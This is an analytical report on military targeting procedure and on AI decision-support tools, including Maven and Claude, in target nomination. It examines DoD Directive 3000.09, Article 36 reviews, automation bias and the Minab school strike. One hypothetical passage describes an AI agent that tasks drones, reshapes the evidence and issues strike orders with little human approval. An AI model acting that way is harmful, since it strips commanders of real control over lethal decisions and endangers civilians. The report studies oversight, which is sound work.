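The phases can overlap. In the second phase, the depot starts as a nominated entity and then becomes a candidate target. After validation, it joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if there are limits on how a force may attack it. The commanders of the land, air and sea components then nominate targets from these lists for a particular period, often a day. Their nominations form a draft of the joint integrated prioritised target list, which goes to the commander for approval.

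The draft target list may include more targets than the force can reach, so planners draw a cut line below the ones they expect to attack. A target above the line may still not be attacked, because an urgent new target may displace it. Hospitals, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

### Who checks the target, and what record they leave

| Check | Purpose | Who decides | Record |
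|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Establish what the target is, where it is and why it matters | Intelligence analysts and targeting specialists | Electronic target folder |
| Vetting | Assess the accuracy of the intelligence | Intelligence agencies advise; the commander decides whether to ask them | The agencies' responses |
| Validation | Confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | The joint force commander, or a board with delegated authority | Entry on the joint or restricted target list |
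| Nomination | Propose a validated target for attack in a given period | Component commanders, agencies and staff propose; the joint force commander or a delegate approves | Nomination list, then the prioritised list |
| Collateral damage estimation | Estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property | Certified analysts estimate; a commander decides whether to accept the risk | Estimate in the target file |
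| Legal advice | Identify legal problems with the target or the means of attack | A military lawyer advises; the commander decides | Legal information in the target folder |
| Engagement authority | Approve the attack itself | The commander who holds the authority under the rules of engagement | Tasking or engagement order |

Vetting is about whether a building really is a fuel depot, for example, while validation is about whether attacking the depot would be lawful and would serve the plan. Vetting is the weaker check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make it optional because vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies, but they recommend it where the risk of misidentification is high or civilians may also use the site. The commander may still attack regardless of the agencies' reply.

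Collateral damage estimation produces casualty figures, but under the manual, commanders may not base their decision on those figures alone. They must weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. If the harm may exceed limits set for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The lawyer, called a staff judge advocate, reviews both the choice of target and the forces assigned to it. The manual describes this role as advisory, and the commander remains responsible.

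These records would let an investigator reconstruct what analysts believed about the depot, which list it was on, and which order sent the aircraft. They are less useful for judging how much thought went into each approval. An entry on the joint target list proves that a target passed validation, but it doesn't show whether the board discussed it for an hour or for ten seconds.

### The faster sequence for fleeting targets

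Staff use dynamic targeting, a six-step sequence within the fifth phase of the targeting cycle, for targets that nobody nominated for the day's list and that may be available only briefly. An example is a mobile missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and may be gone in half an hour.

- **Find:** a sensor detects something that may be a target. Staff can pursue it, pass it to the planners for later, keep looking, or discard it.
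- **Fix:** other sensors establish exactly where it is and confirm what it is, which the manual calls positive identification. Staff also estimate how long it will stay exposed.
- **Track:** sensors follow it. If they lose it, staff go back to fixing it and perhaps to finding it.
- **Target:** staff validate the launcher, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and match it with a weapon. Someone with engagement authority then decides whether to attack.
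- **Engage:** the order goes to a unit, which must receive and understand it, and the unit strikes.
- **Assess:** staff make a first estimate of the damage.

Staff make most of the same checks for the launcher as for the depot, but much faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of rigour to both, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target before they attack it. They also note that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step itself, with "much abbreviated" coordination and approval. A few people, perhaps a crew and one commander on the radio, then make the checks instead of several departments.

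After approval, those involved must keep checking before and during the attack that their information about the object is accurate enough to justify engaging it. If it turns out not to be a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

### Where selection and engagement fall

The doctrinal phrase closest to the directive's "select" is "selected for action". The manual uses it to distinguish planned targets from those that staff identified too late for the current cycle. In that sense, the commander selects the depot by approving the prioritised list in phase four, while the launcher is selected when the decision is made in the "target" step.

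But that decision is the last of several choices. If analysts start with 400 vehicles and develop twelve of them as targets, they have ruled out 388 before the commander sees a list. The commander can remove any of the twelve but is unlikely to ask about the rest.

The directive defines target selection using the word "identification", which could place selection in the "fix" step, where positive identification happens before anyone has decided to attack. If selection includes the decision to attack, it comes later, with approval.

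Engagement is easier to place in the cycle, but it covers more than firing a weapon. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines it as action against a target "with intent to deter, damage or neutralize it", so jamming a radar could qualify. The American manual also lists non-lethal means, such as electronic attack, as ways to engage a target.

Company terms divide this sequence differently. Anthropic's current public policy lists targeting separately from engagement, and a military reader would take "targeting" to include the analysts' work in phase two. Anthropic's narrower limit for DoD mentions only selecting and engaging. Google's reported contract covers "target selection" without tying it to a step. DoD could therefore argue that the term means the commander's approval, while Google could argue that it means the analysts' shortlist.

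### How NATO's version differs

NATO's doctrine has the same six phases but more political control at the start. The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, approves "target sets", which are broad groups of related targets. A commander who finds an urgent target outside those sets must get the council's approval before attacking it.

NATO's formal term for a commander's power to approve an attack is "target engagement authority". The operation plan sets out who holds it, and holders may delegate it further if the plan allows. This makes it easier to check afterwards whether the right person approved a strike.

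Several of the checks differ too:

- NATO leaves vetting to its member countries. Its own intelligence staff carry out "quality control", which also assesses the accuracy of the intelligence.
- The joint task force commander, or a delegate, chairs the board that validates targets.
- NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and normally uses the American one. It also relies on members to measure the precise coordinates that some weapons need.
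- The dynamic sequence has an extra step, "exploit", after "engage", in which forces take advantage of any opportunity the strike has created.
- Staff must keep formal records of decisions and of the advice behind them, especially in phases two and four.

One of the ten reservations the United States entered to the document concerned doubtful cases. Under NATO's text, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be helping the enemy's military action if its role is unclear. The United States replied in 2021 that customary law contains no such presumption. DoD moved closer to NATO's position in 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to have commanders presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If software flags a barn as a possible weapons store, the presumption puts the burden of showing that it is one on whoever wants to attack.

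Some fighting falls outside the targeting cycle. NATO's procedures do not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, and the doctrine has a separate category, "combat engagement", for attacks too immediate for either kind of targeting. An infantry unit that launches a small drone at the soldiers shooting at it would not go through a validation board first. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply, but most of the records in the table would not exist.

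### Maven as a working example

Computers were part of this process well before language models. In their 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe software that searches intelligence databases, assembles target folders, calculates which weapon suits a target and sends the approved list to the units. They class all of it as "decision support technology" and encourage commanders to automate steps where possible. They also warn against relying on automation for expertise. In one of their examples, weather data passes from machine to machine, and someone makes a risky decision without learning that the data has expired.

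No single tool covered the whole process in 2018. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings many of these functions together. It grew out of Project Maven, which DoD started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video with computer vision.

Official descriptions of the platform, including NATO's, are general, but American officials have given the press a few more details. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said people checked what the software found.

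When such software draws a box around a lorry, that is a detection, which belongs in the "find" step. Under the doctrine for planned targets, an analyst must then establish what the lorry is and why it matters, and open a target folder. The commander or a board must validate the target before a component commander or another authorised body can nominate it. A platform can make this faster by filling in the folder and passing it to the next person, but people must still make these decisions.

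For a fleeting target, staff skip the nomination list. In the "target" step, they work out ways to attack it and submit one for approval, so the commander may see the target and the proposed weapon together.

Staff pair targets with weapons in phase three of a planned attack and in the "target" step of a dynamic one. They compare what would disable the target with what is available, then discard pairings that are impractical or forbidden. Software is good at the calculations, such as how many bombs of a given type it takes to disable a runway. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that small changes in circumstances can make these estimates inaccurate, and that the estimates don't account for whether the aircraft will survive long enough to reach the target. Moore told Bloomberg that Central Command had tested a tool that recommended weapons and plans of attack, and that the tool often did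 worse than people.

Information about what a language model adds comes mainly from press reports. In March 2026 The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the system, reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets for the campaign in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Suggesting and ranking targets is phase-two work, which analysts and component staffs would otherwise do. For precision weapons, doctrine expects a certified analyst to measure the aimpoint, so coordinates from a language model would still need that check.

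| Function | Step | Human check that should follow | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining intelligence | Phase two; "find" | Analysts' assessment | NATO, officially |
| Detecting objects in images | "Find", and part of "fix" | Positive identification, then validation | A named American official, in the press |
| Suggesting and ranking targets | Phase two | Validation, then the commander's approval | Unnamed sources, in the press |
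| Recommending a weapon | Phase three; "target" | Collateral damage estimate and approval to attack | A named American official, in the press, about a test |

All four functions come before the "engage" step, but that doesn't settle whether they count as selecting a target under the directive or a company's terms. Software that sends the strike order to a missile battery would fall within "engage", because doctrine includes issuing and passing on the order in that step. Even a simple messaging program would therefore be part of the engagement, although the model that proposed the target would not.

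## Does a decision-support model's output count as selecting or engaging a target?

Under Directive 3000.09, a model that recommends targets probably does not select them if an operator makes the choice. It does not engage them either, because a recommendation applies no force. But two analysts at CSIS want DoD to treat targeting software as a weapon system, and several legal scholars argue that many states must review such software before using it, whether or not it is a weapon. Other writers ask how far the software had already determined the choice before a person saw the result. The answer is the best guide to whether anyone really chose the target, but neither the directive nor the companies' terms for DoD use it as a test.

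### Why a recommendation may not be a selection

The directive lets the software in a semi-autonomous weapon cue potential targets to an operator, which is what a model does when it flags a vehicle for an officer. Ranking is slightly harder to classify, because the directive's list of permitted functions mentions prioritising only for targets that an operator has already selected, not for forty vehicles nobody has chosen. But the list is open-ended, and putting a vehicle at the top of a screen draws attention to it, so ranking can be seen as a form of cueing.

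A ranking model may also fall outside the directive, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A language model on a headquarters server has no warhead and would produce the same list with no missile battery in range. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) similarly uses "engage" to mean applying force and leaves decision-support tools outside its scope. In a later paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". An officer who approves an attack on a particular lorry at a known position can determine this in advance.

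There is also a practical argument that if informing a strike were enough to make something a weapon, maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets would be weapons. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has defended one of its targeting systems by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet.

This reading of the directive has two weak points besides the directive's unclear use of "identification" to define target selection. The first is the definition of "operator" as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If the ranking software is not part of a weapon system, an officer who works only with that software is not an operator, yet under the directive an operator is supposed to select the target. DoD could reply that the missile crew are the operators and select the target when they aim at the coordinates in their orders. In that case, the people who officially select the target may know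 only its location.

The other is a gap between the directive's categories, which don't cover a weapon that people fire at targets chosen by software. If the model's output counts as selection, such a weapon is not autonomous, because a crew has to fire it, but it is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the target. The definitions seem to be based on the assumption that if a person has to act before the weapon fires, a person also chose the target.

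### The proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that DoD applies its own definition of an autonomous weapon too narrowly. The software that commands drones can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when and what to strike, so in their view it can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, even though people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. If the definition covers only the munition, the directive's testing and accountability rules don't apply to the software that makes the decision.

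Bondar and Mande's evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, which uses around 400 types of drone and coordinates them with battlefield software called Delta. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Hitting one target with one small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage, so both armies have a strong incentive to automate. This evidence shows that modern armies depend on such software, but it doesn't show that the software already chooses targets without people. Bondar and Mande write that it will "soon" do so.

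They want the US military to own the coordinating software, put AI at its core and start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now.

The proposal is less clear about software that only recommends targets. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, physical or not, that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A program whose target list an officer must approve does not meet that definition. But they write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers.

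Wood and colleagues suggest a better boundary, between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. The first lets people hand over some analysis, while the second may let them hand over the "morally and legally weighty" choice of whom or what to attack. The boundary is imperfect because both kinds can make the same mistake about the same vehicle, and some products do both jobs. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines data from satellites, radar and social media, and the company says it can also alert users when conditions they set are met. Still, a rule for software that nominates specific targets wouldn't cover fuel schedules or weather forecasts.

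Such a rule would burden DoD less than it might seem. If DoD treated nomination software as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the software would have to meet the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and legal review, but it would not need a senior official's approval. The main burden would come from updates, because developers replace language models often and the directive requires appropriate testing of changes made after a system's first operational tests.

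### Must states review targeting software before they use it?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. This requirement covers more than weapons, but the Protocol does not define any of the three terms.

In 2003, Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, proposed that a "means" of warfare includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". Lawyers had once read the term as little more than another word for weapons.

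Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, applies that definition to three Israeli systems used in Gaza. According to press reports, Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare because they help people identify what to attack, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify. Buchan draws on earlier work by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, and by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who would review even a surveillance system if it processes information used in targeting.

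Klonowska (2022) reaches a similar result with four tests:

1. Could using the software break international law?
2. Will it be an integral part of critical decisions, such as targeting?
3. Does it interpret or filter information before a person sees it?
4. Does the force intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

The third test distinguishes a video feed, which only displays a scene, from target-recognition software, which identifies what is in it. Klonowska gives the example of a facial recognition program that tends to misidentify some women. If commanders relied on it, its errors could lead to unlawful strikes even though the program controlled no weapon.

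These scholars are extending the law as much as describing it. In the abstract of a longer article, *Article 36*, Klonowska accepts that it is "unclear" whether the duty covers decision support that is not part of a weapon. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland also told other governments that it was open to debate what, apart from weapons, counts as a means of warfare.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) is more definite. It says the law requires states to review decision-support software that forms part of a weapon system or of the process by which they expect to use one. It says they should also consider reviewing all other AI that supports decisions to use force or detain people, at least as a matter of policy. A model that nominates targets for missiles seems to fall under the legal requirement. Reviewers would have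 to examine both the software and how people behave when they use it, including their tendency to trust it too much.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and it denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. It reviews weapons under its own policy, which, according to Buchan, covers only weapons and weapon systems, so a "means of warfare" that is neither would not need a review. Buchan also quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that limits a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Under that definition, ranking software would be exempt from review.

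Whether DoD classes a tool as a "weapon system" determines both whether the directive applies and whether DoD policy requires a legal review. Most US allies have joined the Protocol, so they can't rely on the label in the same way. Dutch and American officers could use the same targeting platform at a NATO headquarters, and perhaps only the Dutch government would have a legal duty to review it first.

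The duty has done little so far to reassure outsiders. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct these reviews, and they usually keep the results secret.

### What did the software leave for the person to decide?

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that a person can keep the authority to make a decision but lose much of their control over it. When software filters and ranks the options first, the way it presents them partly determines what the person chooses. They wrongly state that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in all engagements, but their argument does not depend on this.

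Suppose a headquarters receives sensor detections of 4,000 vehicles in one night. A language model compares the detections with intelligence reports, discards 3,960 of them, and ranks the remaining 40 as probable rocket launchers. An officer with authority to approve attacks opens all 40 entries, looks at the images and reports, and approves ten, which missile crews then fire at. Whether the officer really selected those ten targets depends on four things.

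One factor is who set the criteria. If staff told the model to look for tracked vehicles with launch tubes, it was applying their criteria. If it learned what to look for from thousands of past strikes, there may be nobody at the headquarters who can state the criteria. Lavender reportedly scores people on signs such as their messaging patterns and frequent changes of address. An officer can set the minimum score without knowing why a particular person received theirs.

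The officer saw only 1 percent of the detections. If the model ranked a bus as a launcher, the officer had a chance to notice the mistake, but nobody had a chance to notice if it discarded a real launcher. Wrongly discarding a detection can affect civilians as well as the mission. The ICRC explains that an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. That night, that target may have been among the 3,960 detections the officer never saw.

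The ICRC wants interfaces that let users challenge a recommendation, see how the inputs led to it and check how recent the data are. In this example, the officer had the images and the reports but not the basis for the model's recommendation of one vehicle over another.

This officer turned down 30 of the 40 vehicles, which suggests that refusal was practical. It would have been less practical if the missiles had to launch within ten minutes, leaving 15 seconds for each vehicle, or if the officer had to justify refusals in writing but not approvals.

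One objection to this approach is that commanders have always worked from other people's shortlists. If human analysts had reduced 4,000 detections to 40, few people would say the analysts had selected the targets. That is a good reason to ask the same questions about a human shortlist. But a commander can ask an analyst why a vehicle is missing and hold that analyst responsible for the answer. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a modern AI system behaves as it does. The model also processed all 4,000 detections in the same way, so a single flaw could have affected every entry.

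Another objection is that DoD has to classify a system before it enters service, but the answers to the four questions depend on how a headquarters uses the system each time. The questions would therefore work badly as a legal definition. They would work better as conditions of approval, because a reviewer can check in advance whether the interface shows the evidence and whether the procedures leave time to refuse.

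The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, instead wants binding rules. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls for rules that stop AI from being "the primary basis for life and death decisions". Without asking the same four questions, it is hard to say whether the model was the primary basis for these ten strikes.

### When would each text change its answer?

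The texts mostly allow what happened in the example so far. The table shows how the results under these texts would change if the headquarters altered one feature at a time. It uses Anthropic's narrower limit for DoD rather than the company's public policy.

| Text | The example as described | Batch approval | Hidden evidence | An agent prepares the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The officer selects, and the software is an aid | Changes if the officer approves a score instead of particular vehicles | Same label, but a possible breach of the design rules if the software is part of a weapon system | Changes if the agent can launch a weapon without an operator |
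| Anthropic's limit | Allows it | Changes if launchers then fire at whatever the model lists | No change | Changes if the agent can launch a weapon by itself |
| OpenAI's clause | Allows it | Changes if DoD policy requires a person to approve each target and nobody does | No change | Changes if the agent directs the weapon and policy requires human control |
| Google's reported clause | Allows it if the oversight is "appropriate" | Open to argument | Open to argument | Changes if nobody oversees the choice of target |
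| NATO's principles | Apply whatever the label | "Judgment and care" becomes harder to show | Conflicts with explainability and traceability | Call for new tests, because the use is new |
| Article 36, for states in the Protocol | Probably requires a review | Requires a new review if approval worked differently in the first | Reviewers should restrict the use | Requires a new review |

Suppose the officer sees the ten vehicles on a map and approves them all with one click. Ten launchers scattered across a valley, with only a high score in common, are probably not a "specific target group" under the directive. DoD would then have to treat the click as ten separate selections, which is plausible if the officer looked at all ten.

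The answer changes if the officer approves "everything that scores above 90" before the model produces its list. The officer has approved a class of targets, and the model has picked the vehicles. If crews still fire the missiles, the strike fits none of the directive's categories. If the list goes straight to automatic launchers and the software counts as part of the weapon system, the system is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. Anthropic's limit would forbid that version for the same reason it forbids a munition that searches for a class of vehicle. It is less clear whether the limit forbids the version with crews, because a person who fires at coordinates is not out of the loop entirely.

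OpenAI's wording on "other high-stakes decisions" could also apply if DoD policy requires a commander to approve each target, because the model would be applying a score in the commander's place. Google and DoD could disagree about whether one click is appropriate oversight.

**Hidden evidence.** Now the officer sees only a position, the label "launcher" and a score of 94 for each vehicle. The officer still makes the choice, so the weapon's classification under the directive stays the same. If DoD treats the software as part of the weapon, the directive requires data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also requires the interface to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, which a bare score does not do, even if DoD argues that the "relevant personnel" are its engineers. If the software is not part of a weapon, only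 DoD's more general AI principles apply.

The law of war is stricter about this than the definitions are. The ICRC says that those who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, using information from all sources reasonably available to them. Its submission on military AI calls a person who attacks solely on the basis of the software's output a "human rubber stamp". An officer may be able to rely on an analyst who opened the images earlier and recorded what they showed. If nobody has opened them, the officer's approval adds no check on the software's output.

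Anthropic's limit and OpenAI's clause apply the same way whatever the person involved knew, because they depend on whether a person took part or whether policy required one. NATO's principles address this knowledge better, since they call for explainable and traceable AI in every application. British policy also covers more than weapons. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a 2024 British defence publication requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI.

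An AI agent is a model that can plan and carry out a series of actions with other software. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond correlating information to "plan, test, and execute" several steps. Just Security cites the company and finds it unclear where these systems fit in the directive.

In this version, the agent has low confidence in its assessment of the vehicle ranked seventeenth. It sends an unarmed drone to take more images, finds a launch tube in them and moves the vehicle up to fourth. It then matches the vehicle with a missile battery and drafts the strike order for the officer to sign.

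The conclusion under the directive is the same, because the directive exempts unarmed drones and drafting an order applies no force. But the agent now influences the evidence as well as the ranking, because it chose which doubtful vehicle to examine again. The officer will know more about that vehicle than about the others, and may approve it as a target for that reason.

The answer changes when the agent can send the order itself and a launcher carries it out automatically. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as a single weapon system because one uninterrupted chain runs from identifying a target to engaging it. By the same reasoning, the officer's signature separates the targeting software from the missiles, and without it the agent, the network and the launcher form one autonomous weapon. DoD would have to send that weapon to senior review even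 if the headquarters normally kept the automatic setting off.

Anthropic's limit would forbid an arrangement in which an agent sends firing orders. OpenAI's clause might not if DoD had approved the system as autonomous, even though the agent is clearly directing a weapon independently.

If a crew receives the agent's order and launches the missile by hand, a person has intervened. The weapon therefore isn't autonomous under the directive's wording, and Anthropic's limit, read literally, would allow the strike, even though the crew only decided to obey an order that no human wrote or approved.

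States party to the Protocol would also need to review the software again. Buchan says a new review is required after any material change, and gives the example of a defensive cyber program modified to attack the intruder's own network. Software that has become an agent able to task sensors and issue orders has changed at least as much.

DoD may be moving in this direction. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* describes a new targeting doctrine that DoD approved in April but has not released. Under it, a commander would reportedly monitor strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each one in advance. This account is second-hand, from a software company's blog post relaying a June 2026 Bloomberg report, and the doctrine's full text may be more limited. If the officer in the example could only stop the ten strikes,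 which would otherwise go ahead automatically, the system would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. It would need senior approval because it would be attacking launchers across a valley, not defending a base or a ship.

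## How much judgment does a person exercise when approving a recommendation?

An officer who approves a target may have studied it or may have just trusted the software, and the order to strike looks the same either way. In the first experiment to test this on future American officers, they seldom followed wrong advice from an AI system, but they had worked out their own answer before seeing the advice. In the Iran war that began in February 2026, the United States hit an elementary school that U.S. records reportedly still listed as part of a military base. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence.

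### Relying on software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, for instance by attacking a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a launcher. Psychologists call this an error of commission. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person does nothing because the software gave no alert.

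Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust one's own judgment over a program's advice, despite evidence that the program is more reliable. An officer who ignored a program's correct warning that a building was a clinic might be showing it.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Presumably people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

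### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it for a little course credit. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

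Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and were told after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to work out the answer, but in the harder ones a whole feature could be hidden.

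In each round, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. These variations make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

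| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the source was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
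| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed their answer on advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer on advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it, the cadets' odds of making this error were still about 60 percent lower. That estimate is imprecise because the cadets made only 20 such errors, and its standard error is compatible with a reduction of about 20 to 80 percent.

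Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they believed the source had been extensively tested. Whether the source was a human or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, and outside the laboratory it is sensible to trust a tested tool more. But in the experiment, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so sources described as extensively tested were no more likely to be right. Relying on claims about testing protects an officer only if those claims are true.

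The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets did five each, about 44 percent with AI advice). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

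The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. A practice score of 52 percent is hardly better than guessing between two answers, so many members of the public may have had good reason to defer to the advice. The cadets were mostly men, the public group was mostly women, and the two surveys were three years apart. The paper's tables also give higher overall switching rates (14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public) than its text does, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages.

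How far the result applies to a headquarters is also uncertain. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, and nobody's life depended on the answers. More importantly, the cadets committed themselves to an answer before they saw the recommendation. An officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the software's answer first and may never form a separate one. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in that setting.

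Other recent research with military participants has mostly measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of American cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and a 2025 experiment on trust in AI that Lushenko ran within the US military. In their summary, some military participants trusted AI in theory but held a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. Similarly, the West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. This caution is encouraging, but people who express it in a survey may still miss a wrong recommendation at work.

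### How long could anyone spend on a target in Iran?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person reviewing 1,000 targets around the clock would have had 86 seconds for each, and 20 teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, an average of about 430 a day, which would have given 20 teams a little over an hour per target.

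These figures are only illustrations. They assume that every target received a single review on the day of the strike, that the teams never stopped, and that they spent no time on targets they rejected. The number of teams is invented. Israeli staff may also have reviewed some of the targets separately.

The assumption that reviewers started from nothing on the first day is the most likely to be wrong. A July 2026 letter from Senator Kaine's office refers to "preselected lists of targets" used in the initial strikes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes officials developing potential targets in Iran over several years and adding hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. For a target on those lists, the approval on the day may have been the last of many checks, some made without time pressure.

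That makes the 86 seconds less alarming, but even a careful check can go out of date. According to Newswav, the files contained large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old. If staff could not recheck every file before the war started, a commander might approve a target based on a check that was no longer accurate.

Review time matters more for targets that staff find during the fighting. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also describe an earlier case in which 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A smaller staff can be just as careful if the software has taken over only clerical work, but it has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

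Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence. He gave no measured times, and without them nobody outside the military can tell how long a typical review took.

A similar argument arose over Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected fighters in Gaza. Early press reports suggested operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. The Israeli military replied in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders exercised much of the judgment when they set that level, and whoever reviewed the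 names afterwards had less to decide.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN story carried by the California television station KEYT.

DoD has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had said Iran could be to blame. Just Security describes the preliminary inquiry's main finding as a targeting error caused by outdated coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to DoD. According to Kaine's letter,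 the agency's data indicated that the school building was part of a military base. The letter also cites public reporting that one analyst had raised concerns about that assessment as early as 2019.

In July, CNN reported on warnings closer to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays three sources' account that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the software that staff used to develop targets. The sources said the decision to ignore them contributed directly to the strike on the school.

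Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the Minab strike. In the spring, officials thought an AI targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Just Security. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) had reported that the Pentagon investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Claude's contribution, if any, is not publicly known.

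These accounts could all be largely true. Software that works as its makers intended will still recommend the wrong building if its database lists a school as part of a naval base. In that case, Palantir could be right that the software was not at fault, and officers could still have relied on it too much. Petraeus may also be right that a person decided, but we still wouldn't know what that person looked at.

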